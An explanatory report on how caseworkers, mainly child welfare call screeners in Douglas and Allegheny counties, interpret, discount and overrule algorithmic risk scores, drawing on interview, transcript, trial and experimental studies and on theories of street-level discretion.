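# How frontline caseworkers describe working with algorithmic decision tools

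## Who are the caseworkers, and what do the tools tell them?

Caseworkers, such as social workers, hotline screeners and benefits officers, are public employees or contractors' employees who handle individual cases and meet or speak with the people concerned. Many now work with decision-support tools, which are software that gives a score, category or recommendation to the person who formally makes the decision. The jobs and tools vary considerably. Researchers have studied how caseworkers use these tools mainly in child welfare agencies in the United States, in job centres and child protection in Denmark, and in municipal welfare offices in the Netherlands.

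### Three kinds of casework

More than seven million children in the United States come into contact with child protective services each year because someone has reported suspected abuse or neglect, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). A call screener takes these reports and recommends whether to send each one for investigation ("screen it in") or close it without one ("screen it out").

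In Douglas County, Colorado, a wealthy suburb of Denver, small teams screen most child welfare reports. Before the county had a predictive tool, it screened out 30 to 40 percent of reports (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). At least one supervisor and two caseworkers meet in the morning to review the previous day's reports. For each one, they look up the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts, read the new report, discuss it and decide whether to screen it out, which takes about 12 minutes on average. The evidence is often thin. A teacher or relative may leave out key details, or a parent in the middle of a divorce may accuse the other parent. The team is not allowed to postpone the decision until it knows more.

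Caseworkers in job centres have more time with each person and a less clear-cut task. Their formal job is to help people back to work. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes how, in practice, caseworkers in Denmark also guide people through the system, enforce its rules and argue for what a particular person needs. To prepare for a meeting, a caseworker pieces together colleagues' memos, medical descriptions and papers from a union. An earlier Danish study counted more than 20 IT systems and organisations that held parts of this information. The official record attributes the decision to one caseworker, although other people do much of the work behind it.

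Benefits officers decide whether someone qualifies for a payment and how much that person gets, but in many agencies software now decides the routine cases. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that the computer made 77 percent of decisions on Dutch child benefit applications in 2014. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged the application as a possible fraud risk or because a foreign element left gaps in the data. Officers in such agencies therefore work mostly on cases that the software has flagged or could not settle.

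### Discretion, and where it goes

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) called these workers street-level bureaucrats. He defined them as public service workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, which is the room to choose among lawful courses of action in a case. Lipsky argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. They have too many clients and too little time, so they develop routines and shortcuts, and citizens experience those shortcuts as the policy.

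Lipsky gave three reasons why managers do not simply remove discretion from the job. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. The work also requires responding to individual people, and the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Finally, discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them.

Strict rules do not always remove discretion either. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favouring their traditional clients, elderly poor white people, stretched the exceptions. They coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else by routine. Lipsky's example shows that discretion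 does not always work for the client.

Many observers thought computers restrained officials more effectively than rules did. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) makes the best-known version of this argument, and Dutch student grants are one of its two main cases. The officials who awarded these grants once knew many of the applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer made the decisions.

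Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through templates and decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and staff mostly build the systems, run them or answer questions about them. In their account, discretion moves to the designers, who must decide what a vague legal term means before they can program it. For instance, the designers of the student finance system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

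The argument's proponents limit it to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules. For example, a driver who exceeds the speed limit by 15 kilometres an hour owes a fixed fine, which a camera and a computer can establish. A law that requires an official to weigh a child's safety against a family's privacy is harder to translate into code. When Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with van Eck in 2020, they made no claims about social work, although they saw some of the same trends there. They also noted that in complex areas of law, officials can still influence the result through the information they enter.

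Writers on social work also disagreed about whether discretion was disappearing. Some believed that managers, rules and information technology had all but ended it. In 2004 Evans and Harris replied in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* that more rules may create more discretion. As Lipsky had already explained, welfare regulations can grow so long and contradictory that workers have to choose which ones to apply. Evans and Harris argued that discretion comes in degrees and is neither good nor bad in itself, since professionals may need it, politicians may hide behind it and workers may abuse it.

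A caseworker with a decision-support tool falls somewhere between these accounts. Designers have chosen what to predict, which records to use and how to show the result. The caseworker still makes the decision and, in many jobs, enters some of the data. How much discretion the caseworker has depends on the kind of tool.

### Five kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|---|
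| Predictive risk score | Administrative records about a family or person | A number that ranks the case by the estimated chance of a stated future event, such as a child's removal from home |
| Unemployment profile | Data about a jobseeker | A category or probability of long-term unemployment |
| Fraud selection | Claims, tax data and linked files | A flag that marks the case for checking |
| Scored questionnaire | The caseworker's answers to fixed questions | A total, with a category or recommendation attached |
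| Dashboard | Data about clients or workloads, often from several systems | Facts, counts and charts, with or without predictions |

The tools differ in how much a caseworker can affect the output. A caseworker who fills in a scored questionnaire supplies the answers and can often work out which ones will push the total over a threshold. A predictive risk score is calculated from records that other people entered over many years for other purposes, and the caseworker can seldom work out what contributed to it. Douglas County's teams also use a set of questions about risk and safety to structure their discussion, but they don't score the answers.

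An unemployment profile is a form of profiling, the sorting of benefit claimants or jobseekers by a predicted outcome. By 2021 Denmark's national labour market agency had introduced a tool to predict which newly unemployed people risked staying out of work for long. Flügge and colleagues mention similar systems in Austria and Portugal. The caseworker's help is meant to prevent the predicted outcome, so a high predicted risk can be a reason to offer more support or, in an agency short of money, to spend the money on someone else.

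Fraud selection works earlier in the process. The Dutch tax authority used a set of risk rules to pick out roughly a tenth of returns for an official to look at. In a wider Dutch network, System Risk Indication, a public body asked for an analysis, a national agency linked the participants' encrypted files and decrypted only the apparent hits, and a ministry assessed those hits before reporting them to the public body, which could then open an enquiry. A flag gives officials a reason to investigate but does not establish fraud. Yet Zouridis and colleagues point out that it narrows officials' discretion before they open a file, because they no longer choose whom to check.

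Dashboards vary most. One may only gather information on a single screen that a caseworker would otherwise have to look up in several systems. Another may include a risk score among its charts, so the caseworker has to work out which figures are facts about the past and which are estimates.

### What a score of 20 means

Douglas County began using its risk score, the Douglas County Decision Aide, in February 2019. The figures here describe the first version, which the county has since updated. The developers fitted a statistical model to records of past reports from the greater Denver area, using 460 predictors, including earlier reports, earlier placements in care and the family's use of public benefits. They left out predictors based on race. For each child on a new report, the model estimates the probability that the child will be removed from home within 24 months.

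Caseworkers see that probability converted to a score from 1 to 20. The developers ranked past reports from Denver by predicted risk and cut the ranking into 20 equal bands. The 5 percent of reports with the lowest risk score 1, and the 5 percent with the highest score 20. If a report names several children, it gets the highest score among them. Because scores show only rank, a 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10. Douglas County families are on average at lower risk than Denver families, so low scores are more common there.

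Eiermann and colleagues report that children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal from home within 24 months, while children who scored 20, the highest possible score, had a 35 percent chance. The score separates the two groups well, but on these figures about 65 of every 100 children with the top score will stay at home during that period.

A call screener has to decide whether to investigate, and the model's probability alone cannot settle that. Someone also has to judge how bad it is to miss a child compared with investigating needlessly. Suppose, for simplicity, that removal is the only sign that an investigation was necessary. Investigating all 100 top-scoring children would then mean 65 needless investigations. If an agency considered a missed child exactly as bad as a needless investigation, it should investigate only when the probability of removal exceeds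 50 percent, which no score on this scale reaches. If it considered a missed child ten times as bad, the threshold would be one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

The score also leaves out much of what a screener needs. The model counts the people named on a report and their roles but does not use the allegation itself, so a child with no history can score 1 on the day a teacher reports a serious injury. Staff learned in training that they could screen in a report with a low score and screen out one with a high score, and that the score had no bearing on whether an allegation met the threshold for opening a case.

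The developers used removal, which is an action the agency takes, as a stand-in for harm. To test this choice, they looked at later cases of severe, near-fatal or fatal harm. In about 27 percent of those cases, a report made more than 60 days earlier had scored 19 or 20, as 10 percent of all reports do. That is reassuring, though the developers counted the highest score when a child had several earlier reports, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The model was also built to predict removal after a report is screened in, so it does not estimate how much difference an investigation would make.

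Vaithianathan and colleagues applied the scores to calls from 2016 and early 2017, before screeners had seen any scores. Staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children who would have scored 20. Of those screened out, 27 percent were reported again and placed outside the home within two years, or about 11 of every 100 children who would have scored 20. Staff had also screened in 46 percent of the children who would have scored 1, of whom 0.3 percent were later placed. The developers called both the 40 percent screened out and the 46 percent screened in excessive. Some of these decisions may have been right given the allegation, which the score leaves out, but the figures help explain why the county wanted the tool.

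Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, describes its screening tool's output as an informed estimate based on how similar cases went in the past, not as a definite fact about the future.

### How researchers find out what caseworkers think and do

Researchers most often use interviews, and some questions can't be answered without them. A database of decisions cannot show whether a screener loses sleep over a case, or fears becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system they had little control over. But interviewees explain their decisions afterwards, often when they already know how the case turned out, and they tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

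Evidence from Douglas County suggests caution in relying on what people say a tool does to their thinking. About three months before the launch, the developers had staff rework recent cases with scores attached. There was strong agreement that the scores helped teams look beyond the immediate allegation, and several times staff said they would have thought differently without one. In the real meetings that researchers later recorded, a high score changed the decision only twice. Both findings can be true, since a score may change a discussion without changing the decision. Still, the developers were present at the simulation, leadership took part, and no family was awaiting a decision.

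Shadowing, in which a researcher sits beside caseworkers and watches them work, reveals habits they don't think to mention, such as asking a colleague before closing a difficult file. But it is slow, and a few days may miss a rare but important case. The researcher also has to guess or ask why a caseworker does something. Flügge and colleagues combined nine hours of observation with nine interviews, four of them by telephone, and a workshop.

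That workshop, held in autumn 2019 with the Danish Association of Social Workers, brought together around 35 caseworkers from different public services. Workshops let people debate what a tool should do, including tools that don't exist yet. However, people who give up an afternoon to discuss AI may care about it more than their colleagues do, and a professional association has its own reasons for defending professional judgement. What participants say they want is also weak evidence of what they would use.

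Recordings of meetings don't rely on caseworkers' memories. Eiermann and colleagues got Douglas County to film 52 screening meetings, of which 41 recordings survived, covering 207 reports. Staff knew about the camera, and one remarked, "this is why they're watching us." The researchers thought self-censorship unlikely because the teams also chatted freely about their private lives. That is some evidence, but small talk is not what a worried employee would censor. Transcripts also miss what people think but don't say. All the meetings took place in a single county, which has a poverty rate below 4 percent and whose agency controlled access to the material. The researchers' agreement forbids them to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data eventually, so nobody else can check the coding against the originals.

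Administrative records cover far more cases and don't rely on memory. In one large American county, staff could, for technical reasons, see the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared about 130,000 observations from these sessions between 2020 and 2023. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Douglas County tool, which is relevant when weighing the results. Randomised trials provide stronger evidence because chance decides who gets the score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one with child protection workers. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran another that followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. They found that supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for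 other children.

The Northampton result seems at odds with the two changed decisions in Douglas County, but the tools, the staff and the stage of the case all differ, so neither result refutes the other. A supervisor may also shift slightly on many cases without ever saying they had changed their mind. A trial would detect that effect, even though the supervisor could honestly deny it in an interview.

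## What do caseworkers make of a risk score when they see one?

Screening teams in Douglas County saw a report's risk score only after they had decided what to do about the report. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 of the teams' meetings, covering 207 reports, to find out how staff responded to the scores. The teams usually kept their original decision. They welcomed scores that supported it, were indifferent to scores in the middle of the range, and found reasons to discount scores that contradicted it.

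The county introduced the score through a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the developers' project page (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *Douglas County Decision Aid*). The recordings began soon afterwards, so they show staff getting used to a new tool. The county was still using a tool of this kind in 2024, according to a list compiled by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had adopted a similar tool in 2016 (Allegheny County, 2024).

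### How the meetings ran

Teams first looked up the parents' court records and the children's earlier contact with child welfare, which took about three minutes on average. They then spent four and a half minutes on the new report and just under three discussing it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, under instructions to take it into account in the final decision.

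The county chose this order after trying both. For about two weeks before the trial, teams saw the score first, and for the next two weeks they saw it only after reaching a preliminary decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues give arguments for both orders. An early score might save time and reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. A late score might encourage critical thinking. Some people also worried that a team that saw a high score first would screen the report in without further thought.

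Each morning an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams could see scores, and the other teams worked as they always had. Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many of the 207 reports went to a team with access. Even teams with access sometimes had no score to open, because the software ran once a day at the close of business and skipped reports that arrived after 5 pm. Staff speculated about what the missing scores would have been.

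All staff had three hours of training, which included mock team meetings with anonymised reports. The trainers stressed that the score summarised past records and did not take the current allegation into account. In the recorded meetings, one person could usually explain what the scores meant. Others admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used. One compared the materials to papers in graduate school, where you "only read the introduction, results, and discussion."

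### Scores that agreed, and scores in the middle

When the score matched the decision, the team said so and moved on. Team members said that a low score on a report they had just screened out "sounds about right" or "makes sense." One caseworker explained, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Yet those scores had the same weaknesses as the scores that disagreed, including leaving out the allegation entirely.

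Scores in the middle annoyed caseworkers. One team had to decide on a difficult report that morning. After a long discussion, they opened the score and found an 8, which didn't favor either decision: "Which is probably about how we're feeling. It's like, eh?" Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me," and a third called such scores "useless."

These caseworkers seem to have read the scale as running from "no" to "yes", with scores in the middle meaning "unsure". But the chance of removal does not rise evenly with the score. It is less than 5 percent for an 8 and 35 percent for a 20, so an 8 is much closer in risk to a 1 than to a 20, and a team could have found it fairly reassuring.

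The percentages were on the same screen as the score, but nobody in the transcripts discussed them. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff may have overlooked them because the score was more prominent. Or staff may have noticed that the percentages differ little across the middle of the scale. In that case they had good reason to ignore them, since the difference between a 9 and a 12 would rarely settle a hard case.

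### Explaining away a surprising score

Some teams guessed the score before they opened it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8 and another suggestion was 15. When someone asked whether the family had a history, the answer was "not too bad," and the guess stayed at 8.

Staff guessed the score largely from a family's history. One caseworker said that when a report has "29 priors," the score is "gonna be up there." Child welfare history was a sensible basis for a guess, but staff also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, and the model did not use criminal records. The teams had looked at those records a few minutes earlier and mostly lost track of which information the model used.

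Staff talked most about scores that surprised them, and mainly about what might be wrong with the score. They offered three explanations.

Some caseworkers thought the model relied too much on history. One team discussed a child who had been hurt in an altercation with their mother, in a family with several criminal priors. A caseworker said the team would send the report for investigation whatever the score, and guessed that without the priors the score "would be a 1," because the injury didn't affect it. Another team also objected to the weight given to history when it screened out a report that had scored 19, because the concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

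Staff also thought the model gave too much weight to single facts, especially alcohol. One report alleged that the parents abused alcohol but added that they had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol." In their own decisions, caseworkers gave drinking little weight unless it put the child in danger, such as when a parent drove the child while drunk. They did want one fact, a child's death in the family, to produce a high score, and one caseworker said "there's a problem" if it didn't.

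The remaining explanation was that the model had no information about the context. One team screened out a report of suspected neglect that had scored 19. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces," and had eventually got home from school. Another team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent, when the new report concerned a step-parent and the child did not stay overnight with the biological parent. Teams also defended four decisions to screen out a report by noting that the family already had a social worker or a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

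The point about history is correct, and the trainers had made it themselves. A team should investigate a serious injury to a child who scores 1. But the argument is weaker for the family that scored 19. The developers included old, closed investigations because they can still help predict a later removal.

The explanation about alcohol was a guess, and probably wrong if the drinking appeared only in the new report, because the model did not use the new allegations. The explanation about missing context is harder to assess. Caseworkers do have information that the model lacks, such as whether the person making the report is in a custody dispute. But every model lacks some context, so a team can use this explanation to discount any score it dislikes. To learn whether the teams used it well, researchers would have to find out what happened to the children whose high scores the teams discounted,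 and the transcript study did not follow the families.

### The two decisions that changed

The first change concerned a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. The team had decided to screen it out. After they saw a score of 16, one caseworker brought up the child's lacerations again. A colleague said they could be scratches, but the caseworker answered that abuse had not been ruled out either, and the team reversed its decision. They had learned nothing new about the injury, but the score seems to have made them less willing to screen out the report while they were unsure.

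In the other case, a report alleged sexual abuse, and the team meant to screen it out because the child already had another open report. The score was 20. One caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable," and added that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation.

Both teams moved towards investigating, and no team dropped an investigation because of a low score. The county's own checks may have encouraged this. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a plan in which the intake manager and an administrator would review reports that a team wanted to screen out despite a high score, as the decisions were made. Reports that a team screened in despite a low score would only be reviewed periodically, after the fact. A second supervisor also had to approve any decision to screen out a child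 under six. One team's worry that a supervisor might overturn its decision to screen out "because of the score" was therefore realistic.

### Did the scores sway the decisions?

Eiermann and colleagues also used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of screening in a report changed with each extra point in the score. The estimate was a drop of about 2 percent per point (coefficient -0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The researchers took this as confirmation that scores did not lead caseworkers to reconsider, except in isolated instances.

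The estimate is too imprecise to draw much of a conclusion from. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -0.10 to 0.06, which corresponds to odds of an investigation between about a sixth and three times as high for a report that scored 20 as for one that scored 1.

Before anyone had seen a score, the county's screen-in rate was 46 percent at a score of 1 and just under 60 percent at a score of 20. That increase corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.03 per point, well inside the regression's interval. The regression is therefore consistent with both no relationship and the relationship that existed before the tool was introduced.

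The paper does not give the number of reports in the regression, but the standard error allows a rough estimate. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20 and teams screened in about two-thirds of reports, a standard error of 0.04 implies between 70 and 110 reports. If the scores were bunched together, the number would be higher. If the regression covers only reports with a visible score, the two changed decisions would be about 2 or 3 percent of them.

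The main problem is that a correlation between scores and decisions does not measure influence, and a larger sample would not solve it. Even if no team had ever opened the score, decisions and scores would have been correlated if the teams and the model had picked up the same signs of danger. The lack of a clear relationship may therefore mean that they picked up different signs. The regression is evidence against the teams simply following the score, because that would have produced a large positive coefficient.

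To measure the scores' influence, researchers have to compare teams that saw them with teams that did not, as the county's randomised trial was designed to do. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also wrote the transcript study with a fourth researcher, published the trial's results in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They think caseworkers may have become more worried about missing a child in danger. A slight shift towards screening in fits the transcripts, where both changes were decisions to investigate.

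Grimon and Mills also report slightly shorter team discussions in the trial. They note that it had too little statistical power to detect effects on the children's later outcomes, partly because the Covid pandemic disrupted it. So nobody knows whether the extra investigations did any good. The county also chose not to show scores to investigators, to protect their clinical judgement. An investigator could therefore receive a report with a mild allegation without knowing that the score was the reason for the visit.

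### A late answer to a different question

Seeing the score late probably made teams less likely to change their minds, because they had already argued their way to a consensus with a supervisor in the room. In Northampton County, where Baron and colleagues found larger effects on the highest-risk children, supervisors received the score alongside the ordinary case records. Later reports of maltreatment also fell there. But those supervisors were making a different decision, about which cases needed closer scrutiny, so the timing of the score may not explain the contrast. Douglas County tried both orders over four weeks, which might have helped to answer the question, but the developers reported only which order the county chose, not how the decisions compared.

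Each team stated its view before seeing the risk score, so researchers could hear when a team changed its mind afterward. If the score had come first, the researchers would have had to guess what each team would have decided without it.

Many of the disagreements may not have been real, because the team was deciding whether the allegation called for an investigation now, while the model estimated the chance of a later removal. A team can be right to close a report that scores 19 even if the score is accurate, for instance because a social worker is already visiting the family and can take up the new concern.

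Grimon and Mills found signs that caseworkers also consider whether an investigation would help, which neither the allegation nor the risk score settles. In their trial of 4,681 cases at another Colorado agency, which used a similar tool, teams with access to the tool consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions. Among the children whose teams had access, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower than in the control group. Yet these teams did not investigate more often, either overall or among children with high scores. They investigated more of the children who later turned out to have been harmed and fewer of those in better health.

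Grimon and Mills's analysis of the notes teams wrote during their discussions suggests how a score could improve decisions that did not follow it. With the tool, teams seem to have paid more attention to matters the model did not cover well, such as the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. Grimon and Mills think caseworkers may have considered how much difference an investigation would make as well as how high the risk was. This is an inference from notes and patterns of decisions, but if it is right, counting how often teams agree with the score, or reverse themselves because of it, will miss much of a tool's value. Douglas County's families may not have benefited in the same way, because the score arrived there after the main discussion, when there was less chance to redirect anyone's attention.

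### No sign of resistance in principle

Eiermann and colleagues found no overt resistance to the risk score in Douglas County and no sign that caseworkers considered it a threat to their authority. Staff opened it when the protocol required it. Earlier research, by contrast, found that police officers and court staff resisted predictive tools that they saw as a threat to their expertise. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the Douglas County tool may have been too new to provoke opposition, or that caseworkers, who tend not to stay long in the job, have a weaker position to defend than judges do.

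The staff's complaints support this reading. They wanted middling scores to be more informative and the score to be high when a child had died. These complaints suggest that they wanted the tool to work better, since someone who objected to scoring families at all would have little reason to ask for more informative scores.

Still, a morning screening meeting is a poor place to look for objections of principle. A supervisor led it, a camera was running and the team had a list of reports to get through. A caseworker who thought it wrong to score families on their use of public benefits might well have kept quiet there and told a friend or a union representative instead. Staff also had little to resist, since the score came last and did not bind anyone. They might react differently to a score they had to follow.

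### Do officials trust advice that confirms their own view?

An experiment from the Netherlands suggests that the teams' habit of discounting unwelcome scores may have an explanation other than distrust of algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 605 Dutch citizens to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the rest that human consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95 percent accurate. They also made sure that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

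Only 11.5 percent of participants chose to let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 percent did when it came from consultants. About four in five chose the teacher with the worst written evaluation. So participants discounted a number that conflicted with a concrete description, regardless of where the number came from. The Douglas County teams had also just read a description of a particular child when they opened the score, so they might have treated a consultant's rating in much the same way.

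Police officers also trusted advice more when it matched what they expected. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers up to three imaginary crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing). For each crime, the officers chose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers already knew from interviews which place officers would tend to favour. For example, officers expect cash machine robbers to flee by motorway, so a position near the motorway matched their judgement.

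Selten and colleagues found that officers' trust in a recommendation averaged about 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched their judgement and 4.87 when it did not. The difference is statistically significant but small, and average trust was above the midpoint even when officers disagreed with the recommendation. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the recommendation, so a gap of less than 0.4 points would by itself raise the odds by only about 10 percent. The researchers overstate these results in concluding that officers trust AI only when it confirms what they already thought.

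Trusting surprising advice less is not always a bias. If an officer has good reason to think that robbers take the motorway, a recommendation to wait elsewhere is more likely to be wrong than a recommendation to wait there. Similarly, a screening team that has read a detailed report from a doctor may have good reason to doubt a score that conflicts with it. Distrust becomes a bias when people give the advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The police experiment could not establish this because it measured trust and choices but did not test which choices were right. The Douglas County transcripts are somewhat better evidence of bias, because the teams raised the model's general weaknesses only when they disagreed with the score.

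The system explained its recommendation to some of the officers with a reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. They noticed the extra detail, but it had no statistically significant effect on their trust. The experiment may have been too small to detect a slight effect, and a one-sentence reason differs from an explanation of which records raised a family's score.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether selective trust follows prejudice. In a second experiment, with 904 citizens, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in some versions and a typical Dutch one in others. Participants were more likely to follow the score when the teacher had the Moroccan name, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more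 alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to assess childcare benefit claims. Selten and colleagues cite this research as showing that decision-makers trust AI more when it fits their stereotypes, but only the experiment with citizens supports that claim.

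## How do call screeners decide when to overrule the score?

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrule a risk score mainly when they know something about the family that they think the score misses. They may know that a string of reports came from two parents fighting over custody, or that the father whose record raised the score is in jail. County records show that staff often depart from the score and that they caught many scores that a software fault had made too low. There is less evidence that they catch scores that are too high, although most of the reasons they give are for rejecting high scores.

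Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool's highest scores trigger a default decision to investigate, and a supervisor has to override it to close the report. In Douglas County, a team could see a high score and leave its decision unchanged.

### From the call to the supervisor

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The score therefore affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. For these, a call screener questions the caller, looks up the people involved in the county's linked records, writes the report and runs the tool. The screener then recommends screening the report in or out, and a supervisor decides after reading the file, including the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova,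 2022) reports that screeners take an average of 25 to 35 minutes from answering the call to finishing the report.

The first version of the tool, in use until November 2018, predicted the chance that each child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain that each prediction had its own score from 1 to 20. As in Douglas County, staff saw only the highest score on the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or above, the report became a "mandatory screen-in". A report could show a 19 without triggering this rule if the 19 was for the chance of another report.

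Supervisors could still screen out a "mandatory" report if they documented their reasons, and they often did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff investigated only 66 percent of the cases shown to them as mandatory between August 2016 and December 2017. Cheng and colleagues found a much lower override rate, 21 percent, but they counted children rather than cases and used corrected scores, which were not always the scores staff had seen.

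For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors to learn why staff overrule the tool. They visited the office twice within two weeks in July 2021, sat beside staff and asked them to think aloud. The screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, but only seven led to a recommendation that used the tool. Two supervisors made another 14 decisions with it. Most of the evidence about staff's reasons therefore comes from what they told the researchers. Cheng and colleagues drew on the same 13 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

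### Learning a tool without being told how it works

Allegheny County publishes detailed documentation of the tool online, but deliberately told its own screeners little about the model. The designers and administrators worried that staff would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Before the launch, staff had three hours of training on what risk models are and how the county had built this one. By 2021 few could recall which facts the model used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked.

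Staff taught themselves how the tool worked by guessing a family's score before running it, sometimes as a game with colleagues. They also discussed scores across their cubicles, particularly when one seemed too high for the allegation. Some ran the tool without a relative, then again with the relative included. If nothing else had changed, the difference showed how much that relative's records affected the family's score.

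These experiments could mislead screeners. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs, although nothing in the report seemed to have changed, so a screener could not be sure that a relative had caused the difference between two runs. Staff could also change only small details, because larger changes would make the official record less accurate.

Kawakami and colleagues compared what staff believed with the county's documentation. A "weight" here is how much a fact raises or lowers the model's estimate when everything else stays the same.

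| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports raise the score | Right: earlier reports had a positive weight |
| Younger children score higher | Largely right: infants, toddlers and preschoolers counted for more than teenagers |
| More people on a report raise the score | Right for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims; wrong for the number of children, which had a negative weight |
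| Behavioural health and criminal records raise the score | Partly right: records of substance abuse and juvenile probation raised it, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly |
| Welfare benefits raise the score | Out of date: the model stopped using benefit records in November 2018 |
| The allegation makes little or no difference | Wrong since 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation |

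Most of these beliefs were at least partly right, and the mistake about children is understandable. A large family may have more earlier reports and more adults with records, and the tool shows the score of the highest-scoring child. Screeners could therefore see high scores for large families even though having more children in itself lowered the estimate. Similarly, one supervisor suggested that families on benefits might score higher because of other records that often go with poverty.

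One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then took an old truancy case, added allegations of neglect and substance abuse by a caregiver, and saw the score rise when they reran it.

Guessing games taught staff to predict the score, but not to recognise when it was wrong about a child. To learn that, they would need to know what later happened to the families. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) notes that before the tool arrived, screeners did not learn the outcomes of the reports they handled. If that is still true, a screener can become very good at predicting scores without getting better at judging when to overrule them.

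### Reasons to reject a high score

Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they decided mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances of the report. Several of their examples were what they called retaliation reports. Parents in a custody dispute report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score until the tool recommends an investigation regardless of the latest allegation. The model only counts the reports, but a screener who has spoken to the caller may be able to judge the motive.

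This objection was strongest against the first version of the tool, which also predicted new reports. A parent in a custody dispute may well call again, so a high score could correctly predict another report even when there was no harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later dropped that prediction for much the same reason. But earlier reports still raise the predicted chance of removal, and screeners still have to decide how much to discount them, since a parent with a grudge may also be telling the truth.

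Another common reason was that the score counted someone who had little to do with the child. The model uses records about the adults on a report but does not account for the part each one plays in the child's life. In one case, a father's records seemed to have pushed up the score, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other immediate danger and overrode the score. Another report, about a mother with no child welfare history, became a mandatory screen-in when a screener added the father, who had children in other families with long histories.

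This reason is probably the easiest to check, because a screener can often find out where a father lives. But one screener admitted that they didn't always know whether an adult on the report still saw the child.

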